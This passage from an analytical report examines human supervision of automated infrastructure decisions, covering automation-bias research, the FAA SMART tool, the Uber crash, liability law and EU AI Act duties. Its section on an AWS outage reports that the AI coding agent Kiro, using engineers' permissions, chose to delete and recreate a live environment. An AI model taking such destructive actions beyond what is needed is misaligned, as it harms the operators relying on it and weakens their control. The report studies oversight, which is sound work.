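It is also hard to tell from the court data whether a judge who detains more people than the score recommends is predicting badly or is just less willing to accept risk, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have stayed out of trouble if released. The racial differences are harder to excuse, because they appear between people with identical scores.

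Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls to a child-abuse hotline. Staff overrode many of those scores. They could read the family's records and the details of the call, so they had their own grounds for doubting the score.

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. This supports Green's argument where the software outperforms its supervisor, but counts against it where the supervisor knows something important that the software does not.

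His second claim, about false security, rests on individual cases. Besides the Wisconsin ruling, he describes an Austrian employment service that praised its algorithm's precision and then, when people objected, called it only a second opinion. These cases show that officials sometimes use supervision as an excuse, but not how often they do so or whether they would have been more careful without a supervisor to point to.

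An infrastructure operator could reply that most of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare offices, which differ from control rooms. Engineers can usually find out within hours whether a line overloaded or a train ran late. They can also rehearse failures in a simulator and count how many the staff catch, while courts have no comparable way to test judges.

The reply is fair about overrides but much less convincing about monitoring, because research on automation bias began with cockpits and industrial plants and also covers air traffic control. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman published experiments in which experienced controllers used software that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the software when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice the conflict than when they worked without the software.

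Even an excellent supervisor would miss a flaw in the system's objective. If a signal system keeps a side street waiting because its objective counts only vehicles, it is working as designed, so the control room has no malfunction to detect. When an algorithm leaves out something important, Green recommends changing or abandoning it. That applies to traffic signals as much as to risk scores.

### When an imperfect supervisor still pays

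Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A supervisor reviews them all, catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions.

| | No supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors that take effect | 200 | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 2% of 9,800 = 196 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 316 |

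Supervision increases the number of mistakes by 58 per cent. Most of the software's decisions are correct, so even a low rate of unnecessary overrides adds many mistakes. A supervisor who caught all 200 software errors would still leave 196 mistakes from overriding correct decisions, only four fewer than with no supervisor.

The two kinds of mistake may have very different costs, however. If M is the average cost of a software error that the supervisor could stop, and O is the average cost of overturning a correct decision, supervision pays for itself, before wages, when

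*80 × M > 196 × O, or M > 2.45 × O.*

Suppose the software decides when to reconnect grid equipment after repairs. Reconnecting it too early causes $10,000 of damage, and an unnecessary delay costs $1,000. The supervisor prevents $800,000 of damage and causes $196,000 of delay. The operator is $604,000 better off, so it could spend up to about $60 per decision on supervision. If the software instead adjusts traffic lights, and either kind of mistake costs about $5, the supervisor causes a net loss of $580, not including her pay.

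In an emergency, however, wrongly overriding the software can do more harm than missing one of its mistakes. Stopping a necessary automatic power cut could bring down a whole grid, while an unnecessary cut temporarily affects a few thousand customers. Supervision could therefore do harm even if the supervisor rarely made a mistake.

The same calculation works for other rates. If e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors the supervisor catches and f the share of correct decisions the supervisor overturns, supervision pays when

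*M / O > f × (1 − e) / (c × e).*

As the software makes fewer errors, supervision becomes harder to justify. If the software gets 0.2 per cent of 10,000 decisions wrong, the supervisor catches 8 of the 20 errors and wrongly overturns about 200 correct decisions, so supervision is worthwhile only if a software error does at least about 25 times as much harm as a wrong override. The supervisor would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors as they became rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images of luggage for particular objects missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

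An operator can improve the result by having the supervisor check fewer decisions. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of its decisions as uncertain, and half of its 200 errors are among them. If the supervisor reviews only those and performs as before, she catches 40 errors and wrongly overturns 18 correct decisions. The total number of errors falls to 178. She would also have ten times as long for each decision, which might raise her catch rate. However, nobody would review the 100 errors among the decisions the software did not mark as uncertain.

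Operators need to measure both rates, because counting overrides alone is misleading. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign that supervision is real. In the example, the supervisor overrides 276 decisions but is right about only 80.

Experts also reject good advice. In a 2014 study, Brian Hilburn and colleagues gave air traffic controllers solutions to conflicts between aircraft that seemed to come from software. Some were replays of each controller's own earlier solutions, and the controllers rejected about a quarter of those. Many of these rejections may have done no harm, since a conflict can have several safe solutions, but they show that how often people disagree with software is a poor measure of how well they check it.

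### Designs meant to help

The better-supported designs make supervisors do some of the work themselves. Explaining the software's answer has been less successful.

Railway operators are considering two approaches, according to Mussi and colleagues. In one, software reschedules trains by itself and people review its performance. In the other, an assistant helps a dispatcher explore alternatives or tests the dispatcher's own ideas, which should keep people more engaged. A 1994 study by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy provides some support for this. Aviation professionals rerouted flights around storms, and those who saw a computer's suggested route at the start were more likely to accept a poor one than those who had to sketch their own. That is a reason not to lead with one answer, but a list of options can still mislead people if all the options depend on the same bad forecast.

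**Explanations.** Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see exactly how the model calculated its answer were worse at noticing a large error about an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. Mussi and colleagues doubt simple explanations, which they say require blind trust. They prefer displays that show the system's limits, such as how much more power a line can carry, and let operators explore what would happen in different scenarios. That seems sensible for engineers who already think in those terms, but Mussi and colleagues only propose the approach and don't test it.

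A supervisor can be required to commit to an answer before seeing the software's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and similar obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least. Htin argues that the law should treat high-stakes systems without such "friction" as defective if their operators become complacent. Friction takes time, so it would suit the supervisor with 8 minutes to decide about a gas plant, but not one with 30 seconds.

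In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had people take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, these people noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. Control rooms could give operators similar practice in quiet periods or, more safely, in a simulator.

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Htin wants employers to provide such training and points out that US rail regulations already require staff to learn the limits of automatic train control.

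Adding a second supervisor may not reduce mistakes. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs made as many errors of omission (missing problems the software didn't flag) and commission (following its wrong advice) as people working alone. Warning people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, as it is easier to remember to question advice than to notice that advice is missing.

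### SMART: three reviews and few published results

On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began using a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes hours or days ahead. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART's developer, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth $875 million.

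SMART is an advisory system. FAA's *SMART One Pager* calls it a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that it does not control aircraft. A recommendation passes through several hands:

1. Specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia.
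2. The command centre passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on it.
4. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

This arrangement gives supervisors time and authority, which many of the people in the experiments lacked. But the first three steps may not be independent checks. If each group independently caught 40 per cent of bad recommendations, together they would catch 78 per cent. If the second and third groups assumed that the first had checked properly, the total would stay at 40 per cent. If SMART fails to predict congestion, there may be no recommendation to check.

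On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres, which manage aircraft flying between airports. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that the agency credited the tool with helping to reroute 180 flights, and put the average saving per flight at 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total. The rerouted flights averaged fewer than four a day, at three airports that together handle well over 1,000 flights a day.

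The savings are plausible, but the figures come from the FAA and cover only the flights it rerouted. They don't show whether those changes delayed other flights, how many recommendations local managers rejected, or whether the managers were right to reject them.

More than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA on 9 October to pause the tool. They asked how the agency had tested the tool's safety and trained staff, and what standard the tool had to meet before a national rollout. They also asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that a local manager had accepted, and whether the FAA recorded overrides. The agency had planned a 90-day evaluation but announced the expansion on day 50, and Pope notes that its update did not address the questions about testing and training. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that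 one sceptic, Representative Don Beyer, said talking to the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries.

House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes their letter, which says that frontline safety staff "apparently had little to no input" into the system's development and received limited training. If so, the FAA missed a chance to learn from the people most likely to know which reroutes cause trouble in practice, and it expects some of them to judge recommendations from a tool whose weaknesses they have had little opportunity to learn.

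The FAA could check whether managers catch SMART's mistakes by logging every recommendation, each manager's decision and what happened to traffic afterwards. To find the errors that never reached a manager, it would also need to record congestion that SMART failed to predict.

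## Who is answerable when an automated decision does harm?

Usually several people and organisations are answerable for a harmful automated decision, each for something different. The supervisor is often the easiest to blame, even when the operator and its suppliers had more control over what happened. The law protects many infrastructure operators from having to pay the people they harm.

Suppose a utility's software cuts power to a street during a heatwave, and a man who depends on an electric oxygen machine dies. A clerk had forgotten to add him to the list of protected customers. The software and the clerk's mistake both helped cause the death. Whether the clerk is to blame depends on how careless she was, and a manager who gave her 3,000 records to enter in a day may be more to blame. The utility may owe the family compensation even if nobody was careless, or owe nothing because the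 law limits its liability. Either way, the family can reasonably expect an explanation.

Accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear consequences for it, has to fall on a person or an organisation. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that engineers can alter or shut down a system after it does harm, but the system has no career or reputation to lose. The threat of a penalty can't make it more careful, so liability works only if it leads the organisation to add safeguards beforehand.

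### A gap, many hands or a crumple zone

In 2004 the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do.
2. If a machine keeps learning while it operates, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
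3. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

One example is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will fall over time, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

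The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from a lack of prediction. The manufacturer didn't need to foresee that particular wait to know that some waits might be long, and it could have set a maximum. People are often responsible for taking risks whose exact results they can't predict, such as driving with bad brakes. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

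That leaves a narrower gap, where a well-tested system with sensible limits does harm. There may be nobody to blame, but the law can still make someone pay. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this easy to miss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four gaps: in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in officials' duty to explain themselves to the public, and in the duty to prevent harm. A city could close the two gaps in explanation by keeping good records, even if nobody deserved blame. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, so he now seems to see it partly as a problem of power.

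In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, each with partial knowledge and limited influence, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

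One objection is that when many people contribute to a harmful decision, many people may be to blame. A careless engineer is still at fault if her manager was careless too. If so, good records of who decided what would solve much of the problem. They would help less if each decision was reasonable on its own, as with the settings of the data centres and the power line in 2024, which failed only in combination.

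Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why the person nearest to an automated system may be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, that person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control-room staff made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and journalists blamed human error in early headlines. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

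However, the nearest person sometimes deserves the blame, and the concept provides no test for how much control a person must have had to deserve it. Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and describes a case that doesn't fit. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

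### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the supervisor in the driver's seat, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

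| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object; each change discarded the record of her earlier movement |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that she was in the car's path, then held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
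| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Several of these failures followed from Uber's choices. Its engineers added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and no alert sounded during the delay. They didn't program the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, though the company's test drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, in autumn 2017, cut the crew from two people to one. It had no safety division and rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing its drivers, though the few reviews it did in under a year had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy.

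Vasquez's phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said it was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the crash "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions.

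The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, so prosecutors had to decide whether to bring charges. The local office had worked with Uber before and passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

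Matthias's gap describes this case poorly because the crucial failures came from rules that engineers had written, and Uber knew its unfinished software would make mistakes. The problem of many hands fits the NTSB's findings well, but it doesn't explain why prosecutors charged only one person.

Elish's account fits the Vasquez case, at least in part. Before Vasquez was charged, Elish warned that the driver might be prosecuted for a failure that involved much more than her conduct. Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg's life by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame, even though people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails. The criminal process is harder to justify, because it examined her conduct for years and cleared the company in one page.

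### "User error" at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out the computing that many other businesses run on. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, also citing the newspaper, reports that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers using it, and that they didn't need the usual second approval.

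Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had enquired about it. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. Gizmodo quotes the company calling the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

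Amazon didn't deny that Kiro was involved, so much of the dispute is about which cause to name. Each description points to different people and a different remedy:

| Description | Who looks responsible | How to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| User error | The engineer who set up or used the wrong permissions | Training and narrower permissions |
| Tool error | The team that built Kiro | An agent that asks before deleting anything important |
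| Management error | Whoever let one engineer and an agent change a live system | Approval by a second person |

Tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion, as Amazon says, but an engineer with the same permissions might never have chosen to delete the environment, so the agent's choice may have mattered too. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review, which suggests management could have prevented the outage. Managers had also set a goal for 80 per cent of developers to use the tool every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

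Amazon both built and used Kiro, so it bore the loss whether the failure was labelled "user error" or "tool error". It also sells Kiro to other companies. If a utility bought such an agent and the agent shut down a control system, the utility would bear the loss if the failure was labelled user error, but would have a reason to claim from the supplier if it was labelled tool error.

The same argument returned within weeks. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a commentator on AWS, dates Amazon's two rebuttals to about 20 February and 11 March. The second concerned outages on the company's shopping site. Amazon said that in one case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal page. It again blamed user error, but conceded that its systems had let the mistake spread too far. Fortune (2026) reports that internal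 documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor.

### Operators that don't have to pay

The law protected many infrastructure operators from claims long before AI. A utility's tariff, the regulator-approved document that sets its prices and terms, usually limits what the utility owes for an interruption. Under the standard Texas tariff, a utility generally owes nothing for lost business and little beyond some repairs, unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

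The reason is the size of the possible losses. At the $35 per kWh that Texas uses in planning studies, a ten-hour outage of 1,000 MW costs customers $350 million. A utility that charges 5 cents per kWh for delivery would have earned $500,000 for carrying that electricity. Full compensation could bankrupt the company or raise everyone's bills. Without it, the customers who were cut off bear the loss, and the utility has less reason to prevent the next outage.

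An injured person may have no claim even when a utility was grossly negligent. Courts found Con Edison grossly negligent in New York's 1977 blackout, during which Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. In 1985 the state's highest court rejected his claim because his landlord, not Strauss, was the customer for the electricity that lit the stairs. The judges said they wanted to limit the utility's liability.

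Public bodies have immunities of their own. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), a leading case, people hurt in a collision in Buffalo argued that the traffic lights allowed too little time between one road's green and the other's. New York's highest court refused to let a jury second-guess a timing that the city had studied and reasonably chosen. But in 2016 it upheld a verdict against New York City, which had failed to study speeding properly on a Brooklyn road where a driver hit a 12-year-old boy. By that logic, a city that examined its signal software's effects before adopting it would have a stronger defence than one that relied on the supplier's assurances.

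ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is a private non-profit corporation, but it shares the state's immunity from lawsuits. The Texas Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in June 2023 that ERCOT performs a government function under the control of the state's utility commission, and directed complaints against it to that commission. The dissenting judges objected to giving a private company a protection that belongs to the state. In one of the two cases, an investor said ERCOT's forecasts had misled it into building power plants. The ruling also blocked damages claims against ERCOT over the 2021 blackouts.

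Families then sued the utilities that had carried out ERCOT's orders. In June 2025 the court dismissed their nuisance claims and found their gross negligence claims inadequate as written, but allowed them to amend the latter. So when a power cut seriously harms a customer, the body that ordered it may be immune and the company that carried it out largely protected.

### Faulty software as a faulty product

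People can sometimes claim compensation from the software's supplier instead. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make this easier, but as of 5 December 2026 it does not yet apply. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and it covers only products that go on sale or into use after that date. Signal software that a city installed last year stays under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies it.

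The old directive left doubt about whether software by itself was a product. The new one includes software by name, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and exempts free open-source software that its developers supply outside a business. The claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Manufacturers also become liable for defects that arise later from updates they control, missing security updates or the system's own learning.

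Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. When a system is too complex for the claimant to explain, the directive still requires them to show that the defect or the causal link is at least likely. Htin describes a more generous rule, under which the court must presume the causal link in such cases.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If faulty software gave two roads a green light at once, someone hurt in the resulting crash could claim from the supplier, or from the city if it had written the software itself. A driver who waits too long on a side street every morning could not claim, because the directive doesn't cover delay alone.

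### What directors have to watch

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, and that state's courts can hold directors personally liable for ignoring serious risks. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a judge said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need to oversee legal compliance. Shareholders who sue have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by having no such system or knowingly ignoring its warnings, so most of these suits fail.

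Two later cases show what kind of claim can succeed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Automated flight-control software had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down, and shareholders alleged that the board had never set up its own system for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

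If a company relies on software to switch power lines or drive lorries, its board should therefore receive regular reports on how the software fails and how much money it saves. Directors don't have to understand the code, but they would be unwise to leave safety entirely to managers and wait to hear that something has gone wrong.

The duty does little for the people the software harms. The Boeing settlement went to Boeing, because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the duty to risks that don't involve breaking the law. Partly for that reason, a judge in 2022 dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. A board could probably ignore drivers' waiting time without breaching the duty, as long as leaving it unpaid was legal.

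### Who takes care under each rule

Suppose software that reconnects power lines after a fault would save a utility $45,000 a year compared with sending crews. The software has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $2 million, which averages $60,000 a year, while crews cause no such accidents. A safety check that costs $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent and the average accident cost to $20,000 a year.

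Negligence law makes people pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Under the Learned Hand formula, which Htin uses, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The check costs $30,000 and prevents $40,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. Under strict liability, the utility pays for every accident, however careful it was.

| Rule | Who bears the accident losses | The utility's cheapest choice |
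|---|---|---|
| Tariff limit | The people harmed | Software without the check (gains $45,000) |
| Negligence | The people harmed, if the utility fitted the check | Software with the check (gains $15,000) |
| Strict liability | The utility | Crews (even with the check, software loses $5,000) |
| Strict liability with insurance priced by risk | The insurer, in return for premiums | Crews, for the same reason |
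| Fund paid for equally by all customers | All customers | Software without the check (gains $45,000) |

The crews are the best choice when everyone's losses are counted, but only strict liability leads the utility to use them. A negligence rule leads the utility to add the check, but not to consider whether it should use the software at all.

People have the most reason to protect themselves when a tariff limits the utility's liability or the utility is liable only for negligence, because they then bear losses that the utility doesn't. A household might buy a backup battery, but few residents know what their utility's software does, and many couldn't afford one.

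Insurance helps only if the insurer can tell whether the utility has fitted the check and sets the premium accordingly. As Htin notes, insurers also collect accident data from many firms and could spot patterns that one firm would miss. A fund pays people quickly, without an argument about fault, but it weakens the operator's reason to take care unless the operator can lose money too. California's wildfire fund, created in 2019, deals with this by requiring a utility to repay some of the money if regulators find that it acted imprudently.

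Htin prefers negligence to strict liability for AI, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation and is less suited to systems that keep changing. He would have courts presume negligence after unexplained harm unless the developer could show that it followed a recognised safety standard. His concern about innovation is reasonable for open-source developers who can't control how others use their work, but weaker for a utility, which chooses the software, holds the records and serves people who can't go elsewhere.

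Strict liability therefore seems the better rule for deaths and injuries caused by malfunctioning infrastructure software. Applying it to load shedding that the grid needs would be dangerous, because a utility that had to pay every customer it cut off might hesitate while the frequency fell. A fund would be a safer way to compensate those customers.

### Listing who can do what

All these rules work better if people know beforehand who controls what. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose breaking authority over an action into separate powers. For cutting power to a neighbourhood, the list might look like this:

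| Power | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Propose the cut | Forecasting software |
| Authorise it | The engineer on duty |
| Send the command | Switching software |
| Veto it | A second engineer |
| Carry it out | The controller that opens the breaker |
| Change the rules | The supplier, through remote updates |
| Keep the official record | The utility's IT department |

The next step is to find the smallest groups that could cut the power, including by unusual routes such as updates and emergency overrides. If the supplier can update both the switching software and the breaker's controller, it may be able to cut the power alone, although it has no part in the approval process. Two approvals count as one if the same administrator controls both accounts. According to the Financial Times, one engineer and an agent with that engineer's permissions were enough in the Kiro case.

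The method is untested in practice. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tried it only on worked examples and a model of the company's own protocol. In the model, they couldn't establish whether a deployed system would have a way around its final safeguard. There is no evidence yet that operators who draw up such lists have fewer accidents or settle claims sooner. The list also shows who could have stopped an action, but that doesn't settle who should have. The second engineer, for example, isn't to blame for failing to veto a cut that nobody told her about.

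Keeping the record should be listed as a separate responsibility because whoever controls the record can influence who is blamed. After the Tempe crash, an independent agency obtained Uber's data and published a detailed reconstruction. After the AWS outage, the public had only anonymous sources and the account of Amazon, which had built the tool, set the permissions and kept the logs.

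## What do current rules require of operators?

As of December 2026, few binding rules govern how infrastructure operators use AI, and hardly any address how software allocates delays or power cuts. Most of these rules cover safety and security. The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive, but its duties for infrastructure don't start until December 2027, and several protections it provides in other fields don't apply to people affected by infrastructure.

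### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the operator that uses it, which the Act calls the "deployer".

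In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that an operator uses solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

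The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not analytics that suggest improvements without changing the lights. A learning controller like the one simulated in Melbourne would therefore probably count as high-risk if an EU city installed it, while a tool like Google's Green Light, which sends suggestions to engineers, probably would not.

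One of the examples is a signal system that gives some road users priority over others. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a malfunction could cause crashes, gridlock or blocked ambulances, but doesn't mention the people who get lower priority. None of the Commission's stated concerns would apply to a system that never malfunctions and always puts pedestrians last.

For electricity, the examples include AI that looks for anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. They leave out forecasts of demand and of imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but leaves these forecasts out because it sees no direct link between them and the harm. This reading of "direct" is lenient, because a demand forecast that is too low, like the ones Santee Cooper wants to avoid, can leave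 a utility short of power on a freezing night.

The Commission also excludes software that warns a control room of a coming outage, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But staff who rely on the software may miss an outage it fails to predict.

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, which it published in May 2026, before the new definition became law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

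The drafts add a condition that could exclude many smaller operators. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system counts under point 2 only if a government has designated its operator a "critical entity" under a separate resilience directive, so the same signal software could be high-risk in a large city and unregulated in a town. The operator doesn't have to tell its supplier whether it has been designated, so residents are unlikely to find out either.

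The Act also applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers how to produce its outputs. It does not cover rules that people wrote in full and a machine executes. Under-frequency relays and fixed signal timetables are therefore exempt, although either can leave the same people worse off year after year. A household whose feeder is near the top of the load-shedding list gains nothing from the Act if an engineer drew up the list in a spreadsheet.

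### Oversight, logs and incidents

For systems that are covered, the Commission's text of *Article 14* sets out what the provider must make possible for a supervisor, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
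- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item can be hard to meet. A traffic signal can return to a timed plan, but software that is cutting electrical load while the grid frequency falls may have no safe point at which to stop. The operator has to work out a fallback state for each use before anyone needs to stop the software.

The operator must also assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The people assigned may still miss many mistakes, as supervisors often do. But the requirement is better than the older laws that Green criticised, because it explicitly mentions automation bias and requires more than a signature.

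The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute about who bears a burden. Residents may need a year of outages to see a pattern, and in June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court was still deciding which claims over the February 2021 blackouts could proceed. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would have none left to check by then. The logs are also mainly for tracing risks and malfunctions, so they don't have to show how long each street went without power.

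Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 if someone may have died, and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Many infrastructure companies already report incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The law firm says that under the draft guidance, these companies would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under the existing rules. This would avoid duplicate reports of incidents such as blackouts. The AI authorities would then receive reports from these companies only about fundamental rights violations, the one kind of harm that infrastructure operators don't have to assess in advance.

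### When the duties start

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The delay was mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

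Older systems get longer, and some may never have to comply:

| System under point 2 | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New design, first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Earlier system, not intended for public authorities | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Earlier system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |

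A recital in the amending law extends the exemption in the second row to new copies of a system. If a supplier sold a grid-control system to one company in 2027, a private utility could install the same model in 2029 without taking on the duties, provided the design hadn't changed. Control systems often stay in use for a decade or more, so this could exempt much of the private grid well into the 2030s. For systems that learn, it may be hard to say whether retraining on new data changes the design.

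Current rules set a firm deadline for a city that runs its own traffic signals but not for a private utility with equally old software. The utility seems to need one more, because power cuts can do far more harm than delays at traffic lights.

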